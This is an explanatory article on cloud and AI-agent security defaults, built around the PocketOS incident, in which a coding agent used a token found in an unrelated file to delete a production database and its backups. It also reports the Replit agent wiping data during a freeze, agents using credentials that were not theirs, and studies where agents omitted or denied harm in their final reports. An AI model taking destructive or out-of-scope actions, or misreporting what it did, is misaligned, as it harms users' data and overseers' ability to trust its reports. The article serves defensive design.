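# Security defaults in cloud and AI agent platforms: permissions, backups and isolation

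## What is a default, and why does it matter when software acts on its own?

A default is the setting or behaviour that a platform applies when its customer has chosen nothing. Commercial cloud platforms, which rent out computers, storage and databases, have many defaults. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) reference page for *CreateDBInstance*, the command that creates a single database, lists more than fifty optional parameters, and AWS decides what happens for any that the customer leaves blank. The defaults that matter most for safety involve permissions (what a program may do), backups (what survives a mistake) and isolation (what a program can access at all).

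Companies now also give agents credentials for these platforms. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and runs actions, such as commands, in a loop to reach a goal. An agent can do serious damage without anyone breaking in, because if it misjudges something while holding a valid credential, the platform still carries out its request as designed. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes such agents as "benign but fallible" and traces much of the risk to authority that the agent never needed. Very often, a default setting granted that authority.

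### A small shop on a rented platform

A shop that sells tea online might rent everything it runs on from one cloud platform. One service runs the website and another runs the database of orders. The database keeps its data on a volume, a virtual disk that the platform attaches to a running service. The shop has two versions of this setup: production, the live system that customers use, and staging, a copy where the owner tries changes first.

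The owner can manage all this through a dashboard (AWS calls its version the console), a website with buttons, warnings and confirmation boxes. Programs use the API, or application programming interface, a set of commands sent to the platform over the network. With each request, a program presents a token, a secret string that proves what it may do. The platform may also attach a role to the program, a named set of permissions. Roles can be very narrow. In an example from Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, a program may view the files in one storage bucket. The scope of a token or role is the limit on it, whether by resource, environment or type of operation. The blast radius is everything that one mistaken action or misused credential can damage.

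The tea shop uses snapshots to protect against data loss. A snapshot records a disk or database at one moment, and it may be lost if the original is deleted. An independent backup survives deletion of the original, and the credential that can delete the original cannot delete the backup. The shop's owner may well believe the snapshots are independent backups, and nothing in daily use would reveal the difference.

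### Three kinds of default

A setting's default, and whether the customer can see it, can depend on how the customer creates the resource. AWS databases have a setting called deletion protection, which someone must switch off before anyone can delete the database. When AWS introduced it, in *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), it was on by default only if the customer picked the "production" option in the console. The console now turns it on by default without that condition, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. When a program creates the same database through the API, deletion protection is off unless the request turns it on. The API also keeps automated backups for one day by default, though the customer can choose up to 35. Console users can see the deletion protection option on the page, but an API request that omits the setting gives no sign that protection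 is off.

Other defaults arise as a side effect of setting something up. When a customer enables Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual machines, Google Cloud automatically creates a "default service account", an identity for programs to use. Applications running on those machines can then call Google's APIs with that account's credentials. Depending on the organisation's policy, the account may also receive the Editor role over the whole project, which Google calls "highly permissive". Google recommends turning off this automatic grant. It is off by default for organisations created after 3 May 2024, but older organisations have to turn it off themselves. Google also runs related identities called service agents, which the console's permissions page hides by default even when they hold roles on the customer's project. Customers can inspect and change much of this, but only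 if they know it exists.

A default can also be behaviour built into an API that no setting controls. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a customer of the hosting platform Railway reports that in April 2026 two volumes were attached at the same place, which stopped the database from starting. The customer tried to clear the conflict by deleting one of them through the API, but deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the platform's 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. The API command deleted the volume immediately and permanently. Railway had documented that the command was permanent, so this was not a bug, but a customer who knew about the 48-hour window could easily have assumed that it applied to all deletions. As far as the post shows, a person made this mistake without an agent.

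Railway removed the difference after an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Railway changed the API so that every deletion is a soft delete for 48 hours, according to its statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. A soft delete hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period, during which the customer can undo the deletion.

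### Fail-safe defaults and least privilege

The standard for judging permissions is much older than cloud platforms. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for systems that several people share. Two of them apply directly to defaults.

**Fail-safe defaults** means that the system refuses access unless someone has granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965, and gave two reasons for it. First, the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and refusing access is safer for whatever they overlooked. Second, people notice a mistaken refusal sooner than mistaken access. If the tea shop's owner forgets to let the agent read the staging logs, the agent's task fails and the owner finds out within minutes. But if the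 platform allows everything by default and the owner forgets to forbid access to the production volume, the error may go unnoticed for months because ordinary work never exposes it. Richard Smith's review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, compares the principle to a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can use to get in from the street.

**Least privilege** means that every program and every user works with only the permissions the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to check when a permission has been misused. An agent that acts on a mistaken idea with a valid token is a fairly clear example of such an accident, although people now tend to discuss the principle as a defence against attackers.

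Both principles govern access, but an agent can still do damage with the access it needs. An agent whose job is to delete old staging disks needs permission to delete staging disks, and that permission also lets it delete the wrong one. Least privilege confines the mistake to staging but does not make it reversible. To make it reversible, the platform needs further defaults on deletion and backups.

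### Four questions about a mistaken action

Suppose the owner of the tea shop asks an agent to remove an old test disk from staging, and the agent sends a delete request with the production volume's identifier. How bad this is depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What could the credential reach?
2. Could the action be undone?
3. How old was the newest independent copy? (Engineers call this the recovery point.)
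4. How long did it take to restore service from it? (This is the recovery time.)

The last two together determine how many orders the shop loses. If the shop takes *r* orders an hour, the newest copy is *a* hours old and the shop is offline for *d* hours, then *r* × *a* recorded orders disappear and *r* × *d* new ones never arrive, for a total of *r*(*a* + *d*). The figures that follow are illustrative and based on five orders an hour, day and night.

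Under permissive defaults, one token works across the whole account, so the request succeeds. It immediately deletes the volume and its snapshots. The newest independent copy is a file the owner happened to download 30 days ago, and rebuilding the shop from it takes two days. At five orders an hour, the shop loses 3,600 orders placed since the download (5 × 720 hours) and misses 240 more during the rebuild (5 × 48 hours).

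Under strict defaults, the agent's token works only in staging, so the platform rejects the request with an error and the shop loses nothing. If the agent finds a production token in a file and uses that instead, the volume is soft-deleted. The owner can restore it in half an hour, and the shop misses two or three orders. If the soft delete also fails, the owner can restore a daily backup, which is kept under a separate credential and is at most 24 hours old. The restore takes two hours, during which the shop misses ten new orders, and it loses the records of at most 120 orders placed since the backup.

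| | Permissive defaults | Strict defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the credential | Production and staging | Staging only |
| Undo | None | 48 hours |
| Newest independent copy | 30 days old | At most 24 hours old |
| Time to restore | 2 days | 30 minutes by undoing, 2 hours from the copy |
| Orders lost or missed | 3,840 | 0 if the platform refuses, about 3 after an undo, at most 130 from the copy |

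Even with two of its barriers gone, the strict shop loses roughly one-thirtieth as many orders as the permissive one. That ratio depends heavily on the assumption that the permissive owner's downloaded copy was 30 days old. If the owner had downloaded a copy the day before, the loss would have been about 360 orders, most of them from the two days offline. The default that matters most therefore varies from shop to shop, and customers can't tell which one it is for them unless they know how old their newest independent copy is.

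Deletion is the easy case because everyone notices it. An agent might instead overwrite the delivery addresses of old customers, and the owner might find out ten days later. Recovery would then depend on how long the platform keeps its backups. Railway's *Backups* lists retention periods of 6 days for daily copies, 27 days for weekly copies and 89 days for monthly copies. After ten days, every remaining daily copy would contain the wrong addresses, so a shop with only the daily schedule would have no clean copy. If the shop had also switched on the weekly schedule, it would still have a clean copy made at most a week before the mistake.

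With strict defaults, the owner has to expand the token's permissions whenever the agent has work to do in production, and has to pay to store the backup copies. These burdens are part of the reason vendors often choose permissive defaults.

### Why agents strain defaults made for people

A person deleting a disk in a dashboard has to find it, click, read a warning and click again, and may realise at any step that it is the wrong disk. Agents take these steps much faster, or skip them. The founder of PocketOS, lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent deleted the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. Nobody can step in that quickly, so anything that limits the damage has to be in place beforehand.

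An instruction to an agent is a poor substitute for permissions that block the action. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a coding platform, wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during what its user had declared a "code and action freeze", as Fortune reported in *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). The agent afterwards produced a statement that it had panicked and destroyed months of work in seconds, but such statements are weak evidence of why an agent did something, since the model generates them after the event. The freeze, whatever form it took, left the agent able to change the live database, so only the agent's compliance protected the data.

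Agents also use credentials that nobody meant them to use. A program has ambient authority when it can use credentials and permissions merely because they are present where it runs. Goel describes an agent as four parts (a model, a set of tools, an environment and the authority available to it) and attributes the risk to any authority beyond the minimum for the task. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and a job that needed only the ones for reading and writing files. The agent used the command shell, a far more powerful tool, in four of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The American Bazaar reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, used a GitHub access token that was not its own in one case, and in another used a Slack token from its environment to work with systems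 it was not meant to access. People also misuse credentials, but a person who finds a colleague's password usually knows whose it is, while an agent may treat a working token in a file as just another way to finish its task.

Vendors put many of their safeguards in the dashboard, which people use, while agents mostly work through the API. AWS, for example, makes customers type "delete me" to delete a database in the console, but deleting it from the command line takes one command. The PocketOS deletion likewise took a single request with a token attached, and that route had no warning. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, reproduces the request.

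Deletion protection is stronger because AWS enforces it in the console, on the command line and in the API. But a program with permission to modify the database can turn the protection off with one more command, and AWS notes that doing so causes no outage. The protection's effectiveness therefore depends on whether an agent's token allows it to change that setting, because an agent that can do so can turn the protection off after a refusal and try the deletion again.

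## How did one request delete PocketOS's database and its backups?

PocketOS, the car rental software company, kept its production database on a volume at Railway and used the AI coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, the Cursor agent deleted the production volume while working on a routine task in staging.

Reports differ on the date of the deletion. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, places it on the afternoon of Friday 24 April, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies that it happened on Saturday 25 April, the day Crane published his account on X as lifeof_jer.

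Nearly everything public about the incident comes from Crane and Railway, and both had something at stake. Crane had lost his customers' data and had contacted lawyers. Railway was defending its product, mostly through the post by its employee Abdelwahab. Neither account includes the agent's full log, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

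### From a staging task to a deleted volume

According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to PocketOS's services, but it gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab agrees that the token had the widest scope Railway offers, and concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice of scope obvious. The widest scope was in effect the default, because customers who didn't think about scope got it.

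The agent then sent Railway's API a single command, *volumeDelete*, with the token and the production volume's identifier. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent got the identifier. It may have read the identifier in a file, or used the token to look it up, since an account-wide token works across all of its owner's projects.

The second default was that the API command lacked the dashboard's 48-hour window. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API has always run whatever an authenticated caller asks for, and that automated deployment scripts rely on this. An engineer can read and test a script before it runs in production, but the agent composed its request on the spot.

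Railway deletes a volume's backups along with the volume by default, so the same operation removed both. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

Cursor's settings may also have played a part. Coding agents can ask a person to approve commands before running them. Crane quotes Cursor's promises about guardrails and human approval, and he says PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project configuration, but he does not mention whether anyone had set Cursor to require this approval. If nobody had, the agent could act on its mistaken idea and call Railway's API without a person seeing the request.

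### The agent's "confession"

Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and he published its answer as a written confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, and had violated every principle it had been given.

Like the statement by Replit's agent, this is text that the model generated after the event. Readers should be suspicious of it, because the agent confessed to breaking a rule that, as quoted, did not cover what it had done. The rule forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Crane read the answer as proof that the agent had ignored its safety rules, but it fits just as well with a model that apologises for as much as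 possible when confronted.

Experiments give further reason not to rely on such accounts. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline, ran agents in them, and used code rather than the agent's judgment to determine whether harm had occurred. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

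Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, found a lower rate of false reports among small open-weight models. At least 4% of the reports these agents wrote after doing damage missed or denied the damage. In another 17% of damaging trials, the agent ran out of turns before reporting anything. Both groups tested whether agents accurately describe what they did, which anyone with access to the system can check. An agent's account of why it did something is harder to check, and neither result gives a reason to trust it more.

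Parts of the PocketOS confession are checkable in principle, because the agent's log would show whether it had looked up the volume or opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request. Testing the claim that it had "guessed" would instead take an experiment like the one Wang and colleagues ran on the Replit deletion. They built two copies of a coding project that differed only in whether its tests ran on the production database. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions where the tests ran on that database, and in none of the 15 where they ran on a temporary one. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, wiped nothing in 60 further sessions. For PocketOS, an experimenter could vary whether the volume's name or the API's reply identified the volume as production. If the agent deleted clearly labelled production volumes as often as unlabelled ones, the explanation in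 the confession would look doubtful.

### Why the written rules stopped nothing

Crane wrote that two safeguards had failed at once, Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules. Both were text given to the model along with its task, and like the freeze at Replit, they did not prevent the agent from acting. Railway's API received a valid token and a command, and nothing in the request showed that a rule on Crane's side forbade the command. Enforcing the rule would have required a program outside the model. Cursor could have blocked the command, or Railway could have rejected the token or held the deletion for confirmation.

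Crane came to much the same view and called system prompts, the standing instructions that a vendor gives a model, "advisory, not enforcing". *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on how insurers might assess losses from AI systems, also finds that instructions reportedly existed but that no technical control enforced the production boundary. It attributes the failure to a token with broad permissions that the agent could reach, and to backups stored where a single deletion removed them too.

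Written rules influence agents, and some models follow them quite reliably. In eight replications of incidents where an agent had broken an explicit instruction, Wang and colleagues found that two OpenAI models caused no harm, while the other three models caused harm in 23% to 30% of sessions. The researchers also repeated the rule in the user's message in the replications that each model had failed most often. Harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of these sessions, compared with 85% to 98% without the repeated rule. Because the researchers picked cases that the models tended to fail, these figures are poor evidence of how often a rule fails in ordinary work. They do show that repeating a rule is a weak remedy once an agent has a reason to take the harmful step.

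A note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence worked better. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, although rates for the other four models remained as high as 62%. The PocketOS rule was a general prohibition about git. It included no warning that the volume held production data or that deleting it would also delete its backups.

### Where Crane and Railway disagree

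Crane and Railway agree on the main sequence of events but disagree about tokens and backups. Railway's documentation partly supports each side.

Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", the Unix account with full control of a computer. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already had narrower tokens, including one limited to a single environment of a project. Railway's developer documentation, *Public API*, describes such a token, so Crane was wrong about environments.

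Crane was closer to the truth about limiting tokens to certain operations. The documentation mentions no dashboard token that can, for example, manage domains but not delete volumes. It describes more finely divided permissions only for third-party apps that users authorize. A company's public web addresses normally belong to production, so a token for managing them would have needed access to the production environment. As far as the documentation shows, it could then have deleted the production volume too. The narrower token would have protected PocketOS if the job had concerned only staging. For the job Crane describes, it might have protected PocketOS's other projects but still left this database exposed.

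**Backups.** Crane wrote that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. In December 2026, Railway's *Backups* page still contained the warning he quoted, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". Railway's guide for Postgres users, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, explains that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume.

This does not establish where the backups were physically stored. When a customer asked about this in *Backup security / reliability* (char-perc), someone replied on Railway's forum that internal infrastructure "will not be discussed publicly". Customers had noticed the risk before the incident. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* (tlonny), a customer who often wiped test volumes worried about one day wiping production and losing the backups too. Another user answered that there seemed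 to be no way to protect them.

In its defence, Railway says it also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. Abdelwahab adds that the agent's request caused a cascading delete, in which deleting one record automatically deletes the records that depend on it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. The wording suggests that some backup data still existed after its entry disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with the warning that wiping a volume deletes all backups. Perhaps Railway removes the entries first and erases the data later, but Abdelwahab does not explain this. Jake Cooper, Railway's founder and chief executive, told Leib that the company keeps both user backups and disaster backups, but did not say which the restored data came from.

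Crane's statement that his newest usable copy was three months old and Railway's statement that newer data survived can therefore both be true, because Crane could use only the copies he could see. Railway's disaster backups outlasted the deletion, as independent backups should, but PocketOS could not restore from them itself and did not know whether anyone could. According to Railway's Postgres guide, only offsite dumps, which are copies of the database that customers export themselves, survive the deletion of a volume, so customers who follow the guide would not rely on Railway's disaster backups.

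Cooper described the command as a call to a "legacy endpoint", which seems to mean that Railway had not yet brought it up to the dashboard's standard, not that customers had mostly stopped using it. Customers were still using *volumeDelete* months later, and a reply written on Railway's behalf in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* (sungkhum) calls it the API's command for deleting a volume without a grace period.

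### Thirty hours of waiting and thirty minutes of work

Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. By the time Crane wrote his post, PocketOS had restored the three-month-old copy and its customers were operating again, with large gaps in their records. The company was therefore not offline for all of what Leib calls 30 hours of chaos.

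Because of those gaps, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from PocketOS's database, although Stripe was still billing them.

Railway restored the missing data on Sunday 26 April, according to Leib. (Tom's Hardware dates Crane's announcement 27 April, possibly because of time zones.) Crane and Cooper both said that the data was restored within 30 minutes of Cooper getting involved. Crane praised Cooper for stepping in "the moment he found out", though Crane's first post had quoted Cooper's reply on X that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

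The half hour covers only the technical work. PocketOS got its recent data back about two days after the mistake, and most of that time seems to have been spent finding out that a usable copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it. Railway reports that PocketOS has all its data back. Neither company describes what happened to the bookings that rental businesses had entered into the old copy over the weekend, which somebody would have had to merge with the restored database.

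### Railway's repairs

Railway dealt with the API first. Its *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) gives the incident as the reason for the new 48-hour delay. Railway also began to delay the deletion of backups, so that they would stay visible while the volume was still recoverable.

Cooper used the occasion to promote a product called Guardrails, which lets a team's administrators block other members from taking certain actions. According to Abdelwahab, it had two policies at the time, one restricting the creation of public Railway web addresses and the other restricting public network proxies. Neither would have prevented the deletion of a volume.

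Railway's 48-hour delay on deleting volumes was still in force in August 2026, when a customer mistook it for a bug. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon) describes the customer's attempts, about five in all, to delete a volume left over from a database migration through both the command line and the API. Each time, Railway reported that it had deleted the volume, but the volume was still on the list. After the customer filed a bug report, an automated reply from Railway explained that the volume was in its waiting period and that it had emailed a restoration link when the deletion was queued. The customer accepted this but pointed out that the success message did not mention the waiting period and that the dashboard did not show volumes without an attached service. An owner who overlooks the email may therefore not learn that the deletion of such a volume can still be undone.

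The delay also apparently doesn't protect a volume that a customer wipes, meaning empties without deleting. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) describes a customer who accidentally replaced a production volume on 7 May, two weeks after the PocketOS incident. The reply was that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but apparently not a wiped one. It also stated that backups are opt-in, so a customer who has never set any up has none to restore. Railway now also offers Postgres users continuous archiving, which allows recovery to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, but customers have to switch it on themselves.

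Tokens have changed least. Abdelwahab promised in April that Railway would review how customers create them. In December the documentation listed the same kinds of token as his post had, and it still listed no dashboard token limited to certain types of operation. Railway now explains in the documentation that selecting "No workspace" when creating a token gives it the broadest scope.

Railway's newer way of connecting agents avoids leaving a long-lived token in a file. The customer logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and the agent gets a short-lived token. But Railway also advertises a single command that sets up both this connection and its command-line tool, and in the sample session shown with it, the setup step leaves the agent "signed in as you". An agent with its owner's login on the command line may be able to do most of what the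 owner can, including deleting a production volume, although since the repairs the owner would at least have two days to notice.

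## Why do tokens and roles allow more than the task needs, and how can they be narrowed?

PocketOS created a token to manage web addresses, but that token could also delete a production database. Credentials often allow more than their purpose requires, and the problem starts with how platforms decide whether to carry out a request.

When a request arrives, the platform identifies the sender, the operation and the resource, then looks for a rule that covers the combination. AWS customers write these rules as policies. Each statement in a policy has an effect (allow or deny), a list of actions and a list of resources. AWS refuses a request if no statement allows it. If one statement allows the request and another denies it, AWS also refuses it, as AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* notes.

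AWS's decision procedure follows Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, so the excess permissions come from the "allow" statements, which a customer or a setup tool has to write before anything works. A broad statement is easier to write than a narrow one, because an asterisk in the list of resources matches everything, including resources the customer hasn't created yet.

A credential can be limited by resource (this database but not that one), by environment (staging but not production) and by operation (reading but not deleting). Suppose the tea shop has a website, a database and a file store, each in both staging and production, and a program can read, create, change or delete each of them. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible permissions. An agent that adjusts the staging database needs two, to read it and to change it. A token for the whole account grants all 24. Limiting the token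 to staging leaves 12, and limiting it to the staging database leaves 4. Getting down to 2 also requires limiting the operations to reading and changing.

Reading the staging website and deleting the production database add equally to the count, so it is a poor measure of danger. But it does show that if a platform offers only one or two of these limits, most tokens will have permissions they don't need, however careful the customer is.

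### What each Railway token can delete

Railway offers three kinds of token in its dashboard. It also supports OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in through a browser and grant an app limited access without giving it a password.

| Credential | What it reaches | Can it delete a volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach, in every workspace | Yes, if the owner's role allows it |
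| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Yes, it is equivalent to an admin |
| Project token | One environment of one project | Yes, according to a customer |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects the user selects | Only with admin access |

Account, workspace and project tokens differ in how much they reach. Railway offers no choice of operations when a customer creates one.

Some Railway customers can use access groups to control which projects each team member can open. But a workspace token represents the workspace rather than a person, so it belongs to no group, and Railway's *Access groups* warns that it reaches every project. A company could limit each engineer to two projects and still give an agent a token that reaches every project in the workspace.

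Railway recommends project tokens for deploying to production because a leaked token then exposes one environment instead of the whole account. In *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, a customer, 0xsikipon, found that these tokens can still create, update and delete volumes in that environment but can't rename them. The rename command includes the volume's identifier but not its environment, so Railway can't check the request against the token's scope and refuses it. The customer's only workaround was to use a workspace or account token. The missing permission therefore pushes customers towards a broader credential for a harmless operation, even though the project token can already delete the data.

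Railway does limit which operations people can perform. According to Railway's *Feedback* page on roles, a workspace Member can create and configure services and volumes but cannot delete services, volumes or projects. According to Railway's *Project Members*, a project's Editors also cannot perform destructive actions such as deleting services.

These limits may carry over to account tokens. In the Railway forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, someone told mariocodesforfun that tokens "should inherit" the access of the user who made them. A Railway employee's answer in another thread, *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, is consistent with this. brezzy1337 had complained of a token that could create services but not delete them. The employee concluded that it must be an OAuth token, which needs admin access for deletions, and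 added that a personal token would skip that check and work because the customer had the Admin role.

If both replies are right, an owner can keep an agent from deleting volumes by inviting a second user as a Member and giving the agent that user's account token. Account tokens are the broadest type on Railway's list, but this one would be unable to delete a volume, even though the narrower project token can. Neither reply reports testing this, so an owner should try it on a throwaway volume before relying on it.

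### Read-only access for agents

In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, another customer, dimau, feared that an agent might delete production data and asked for a read-only token. The accepted answer was that Railway has none. The suggested alternative was to use Railway's connection for AI tools and, as PocketOS had done, to give the agent written rules, in this case to ask before doing anything destructive.

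The answer is correct about tokens from the dashboard, but OAuth has a read-only level. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and admin access for workspaces, and viewer and member access for projects. Railway also mentions an admin level for projects in its instructions to AI agents, and the employee who answered brezzy1337 said that level was sufficient for deletions. Users can't grant more access than their own role has. But to get a viewer token for a home-made agent, the customer has to register an app and build the login procedure, which takes much more work than copying a token from a settings page.

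For agents, Railway recommends its ready-made connection, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside services. According to Railway, editors such as Cursor reuse the login of its command-line tool by default, and customers who want OAuth instead have to add an option to the setup command. The connection doesn't accept project tokens, which Railway recommends for production, because Railway wants a user's identity for billing and audit records.

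Railway also gives agents conflicting instructions. It advises them to choose the narrowest token that does the job, but it directs an agent on the user's machine to the command-line tool because that is "the shortest path".

Railway has since added a third Guardrails policy, which restricts the sources members can deploy code from, but none of the three covers deletion.

Other platforms show that ordinary tokens can be limited to certain operations. Cloudflare (2026) added a permission for its access-control product that lets a token revoke users' sessions but not change the organisation's other settings. GitLab's *Customer Feedback* describes a test of tokens limited to chosen projects, with separate read and write permissions for each type of resource. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) describes five ready-made sets of permissions, one of them read-only. Presets seem especially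 useful because the customers most likely to create a token with too many permissions are those who would not work through a long list of checkboxes.

### The role that AWS's agent toolkit creates

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running agents. AWS's starter toolkit for it sets up an agent with a few commands. The agent needs a role, and AWS's *Runtime Permissions* explains that the toolkit creates one if the developer doesn't name one. The developer never has to see the role's policy.

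Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined this role and reported it to AWS in November 2025. The company sells products that look for agents with too many permissions, so it benefits from such findings, but its main evidence is the policy's text.

One statement in the policy lets the agent fetch container images, which are packages holding a program and the files it needs. AWS stores these images in repositories, and an agent that runs from an image needs access only to the repository that holds it. The toolkit's statement ended in *repository/\**, which matches every repository.

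A company might have 40 repositories in one AWS region, one of them for its customer service agent. A permission that names this repository covers only that one, while a permission ending in *repository/\** covers all 40, including 39 the agent doesn't need. If the company adds ten more, the broad permission will cover those too, without anyone editing it.

Narrowing the broad statement takes very little work. A 2025 Japanese tutorial on Zenn, a site for developers, replaces it with a single line that lets the agent fetch images only from its own repository. Pulumi, which makes tools for managing cloud resources, publishes an example role that also names one repository, but keeps an asterisk for the action that obtains the login token for AWS's image store. AWS does the same in its own samples, so an asterisk is a mistake only if the action could have been limited to something smaller.

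For accidental damage, the image permission isn't the most worrying part of the role. It allows reading, so an agent could expose the source code or configuration of 39 other programs but could not delete or alter them. Unit 42 found that the role also covered three kinds of resource belonging to other agents in the account:

- their memories, where AgentCore keeps past conversations and context
- their code interpreters, which run code that an agent writes
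- their runtimes, through which one agent can start another

The memory permissions included writing as well as reading. An agent would need the identifier of another agent's memory to use it, so an accident is less likely but still possible. If a developer copies the production agent's configuration file to a test agent and forgets to change the identifier, the test agent writes its trial conversations into the production agent's memory. With a narrower role, AWS would refuse the first write, and the developer would find the error immediately.

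Permission to use interpreters and runtimes also extends an agent's reach indirectly. A code interpreter has its own role, and code running in it acts with that role's permissions, not the agent's. An agent can therefore use its own permissions and those of everything it can start. Suppose an account has six agents, and only one has an interpreter that can write to the production database. If their roles name individual resources, only that agent can change the database. If all six have the toolkit's role, they can all change it, including an agent built to summarise meetings. A person reviewing the summariser's role would not see this, because the role doesn't mention the database.

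AWS did not dispute the findings. It told Unit 42 that the generated roles have "a flat permission structure" that does not follow least privilege, and that they "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation, but Unit 42 mentions no change to the roles themselves.

### What AWS's tools grant now

AWS's guide to the toolkit gives two versions of the image permission. Its production advice limits the permission to a single repository, while the full sample role uses the wildcard `repository/*`. The sample omits the permissions for memories, interpreters and runtimes that Unit 42 found. AWS may have removed them from the toolkit, or the sample may never have matched what the toolkit creates.

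AWS says the toolkit now uploads an agent's code directly unless the developer asks for a container. In AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, the sample role for direct uploads grants no access to image repositories, though the sample for containers still grants access to *repository/\**. If the toolkit's roles match these samples, the default role no longer gives access to the 40 repositories.

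AWS now recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. Its defaults are harder to establish because AWS's descriptions conflict. Kashinath (2026) writes in *docs*, the tool's permissions guide, that it creates roles with policies limited to the specific resource. That would fix the fault Unit 42 found. But AWS tells customers on its best practices page not to use CLI-generated policies in production because they "grant broad access".

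The two statements may be about different policies. In April 2026, AWS placed a similar warning directly below an instruction to attach a policy to the developer's own account, so the warning may concern the person deploying the agent rather than the agent itself. The older toolkit's command was also called *agentcore*, which adds to the confusion. A customer can check what a particular agent is allowed to do by reading the policy on its role.

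The deployment step also has broad permissions by default. The CLI passes a description of the wanted resources to CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates, changes and deletes resources to match. CloudFormation uses a separate role, which can do nearly everything in the account (AdministratorAccess) unless an administrator has restricted it. Kashinath presents this separation as a benefit because developers themselves can then work with narrow permissions. That holds when developers read what they deploy. But if a coding agent writes a mistaken description and runs the deployment command, CloudFormation makes those changes with administrator permissions. A reviewer of the guide, which Kashinath submitted as tejaskash, commented, "we really do require some crazy permissions atm."

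### Google's default identity for agents

Google Cloud's equivalent service is Vertex AI Agent Engine. By default, an agent there ran under a service agent, an identity that Google creates and manages. Unit 42's *Double Agents* found that this identity could list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. An agent that answered questions about opening hours could therefore have read payroll files stored in the same project.

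Because these permissions were read-only, an agent that misused them by accident could not have destroyed the files. It might still have quoted the files to the wrong person, and a backup cannot undo that disclosure.

The agent's credentials also carried broad OAuth scopes, which define the Google services a credential may be used with. The scopes potentially extended to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and the customer could not edit them. They gave no access by themselves, because Google also requires a permission for the data and did not grant it by default. Unit 42 calls this permission check an effective boundary but still objects to the scopes. The objection is reasonable, because if a customer later granted one of the missing permissions for another purpose, the scopes would not stop the agent from using it.

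Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which identities the service uses. It advises customers to supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. Unit 42 says its original test code may no longer work because Google has changed how customers deploy agents since the research. Unit 42 does not report that Google narrowed the default identity's permissions, and Google's advice to replace that identity suggests that customers should not assume it did.

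### Tokens that expire

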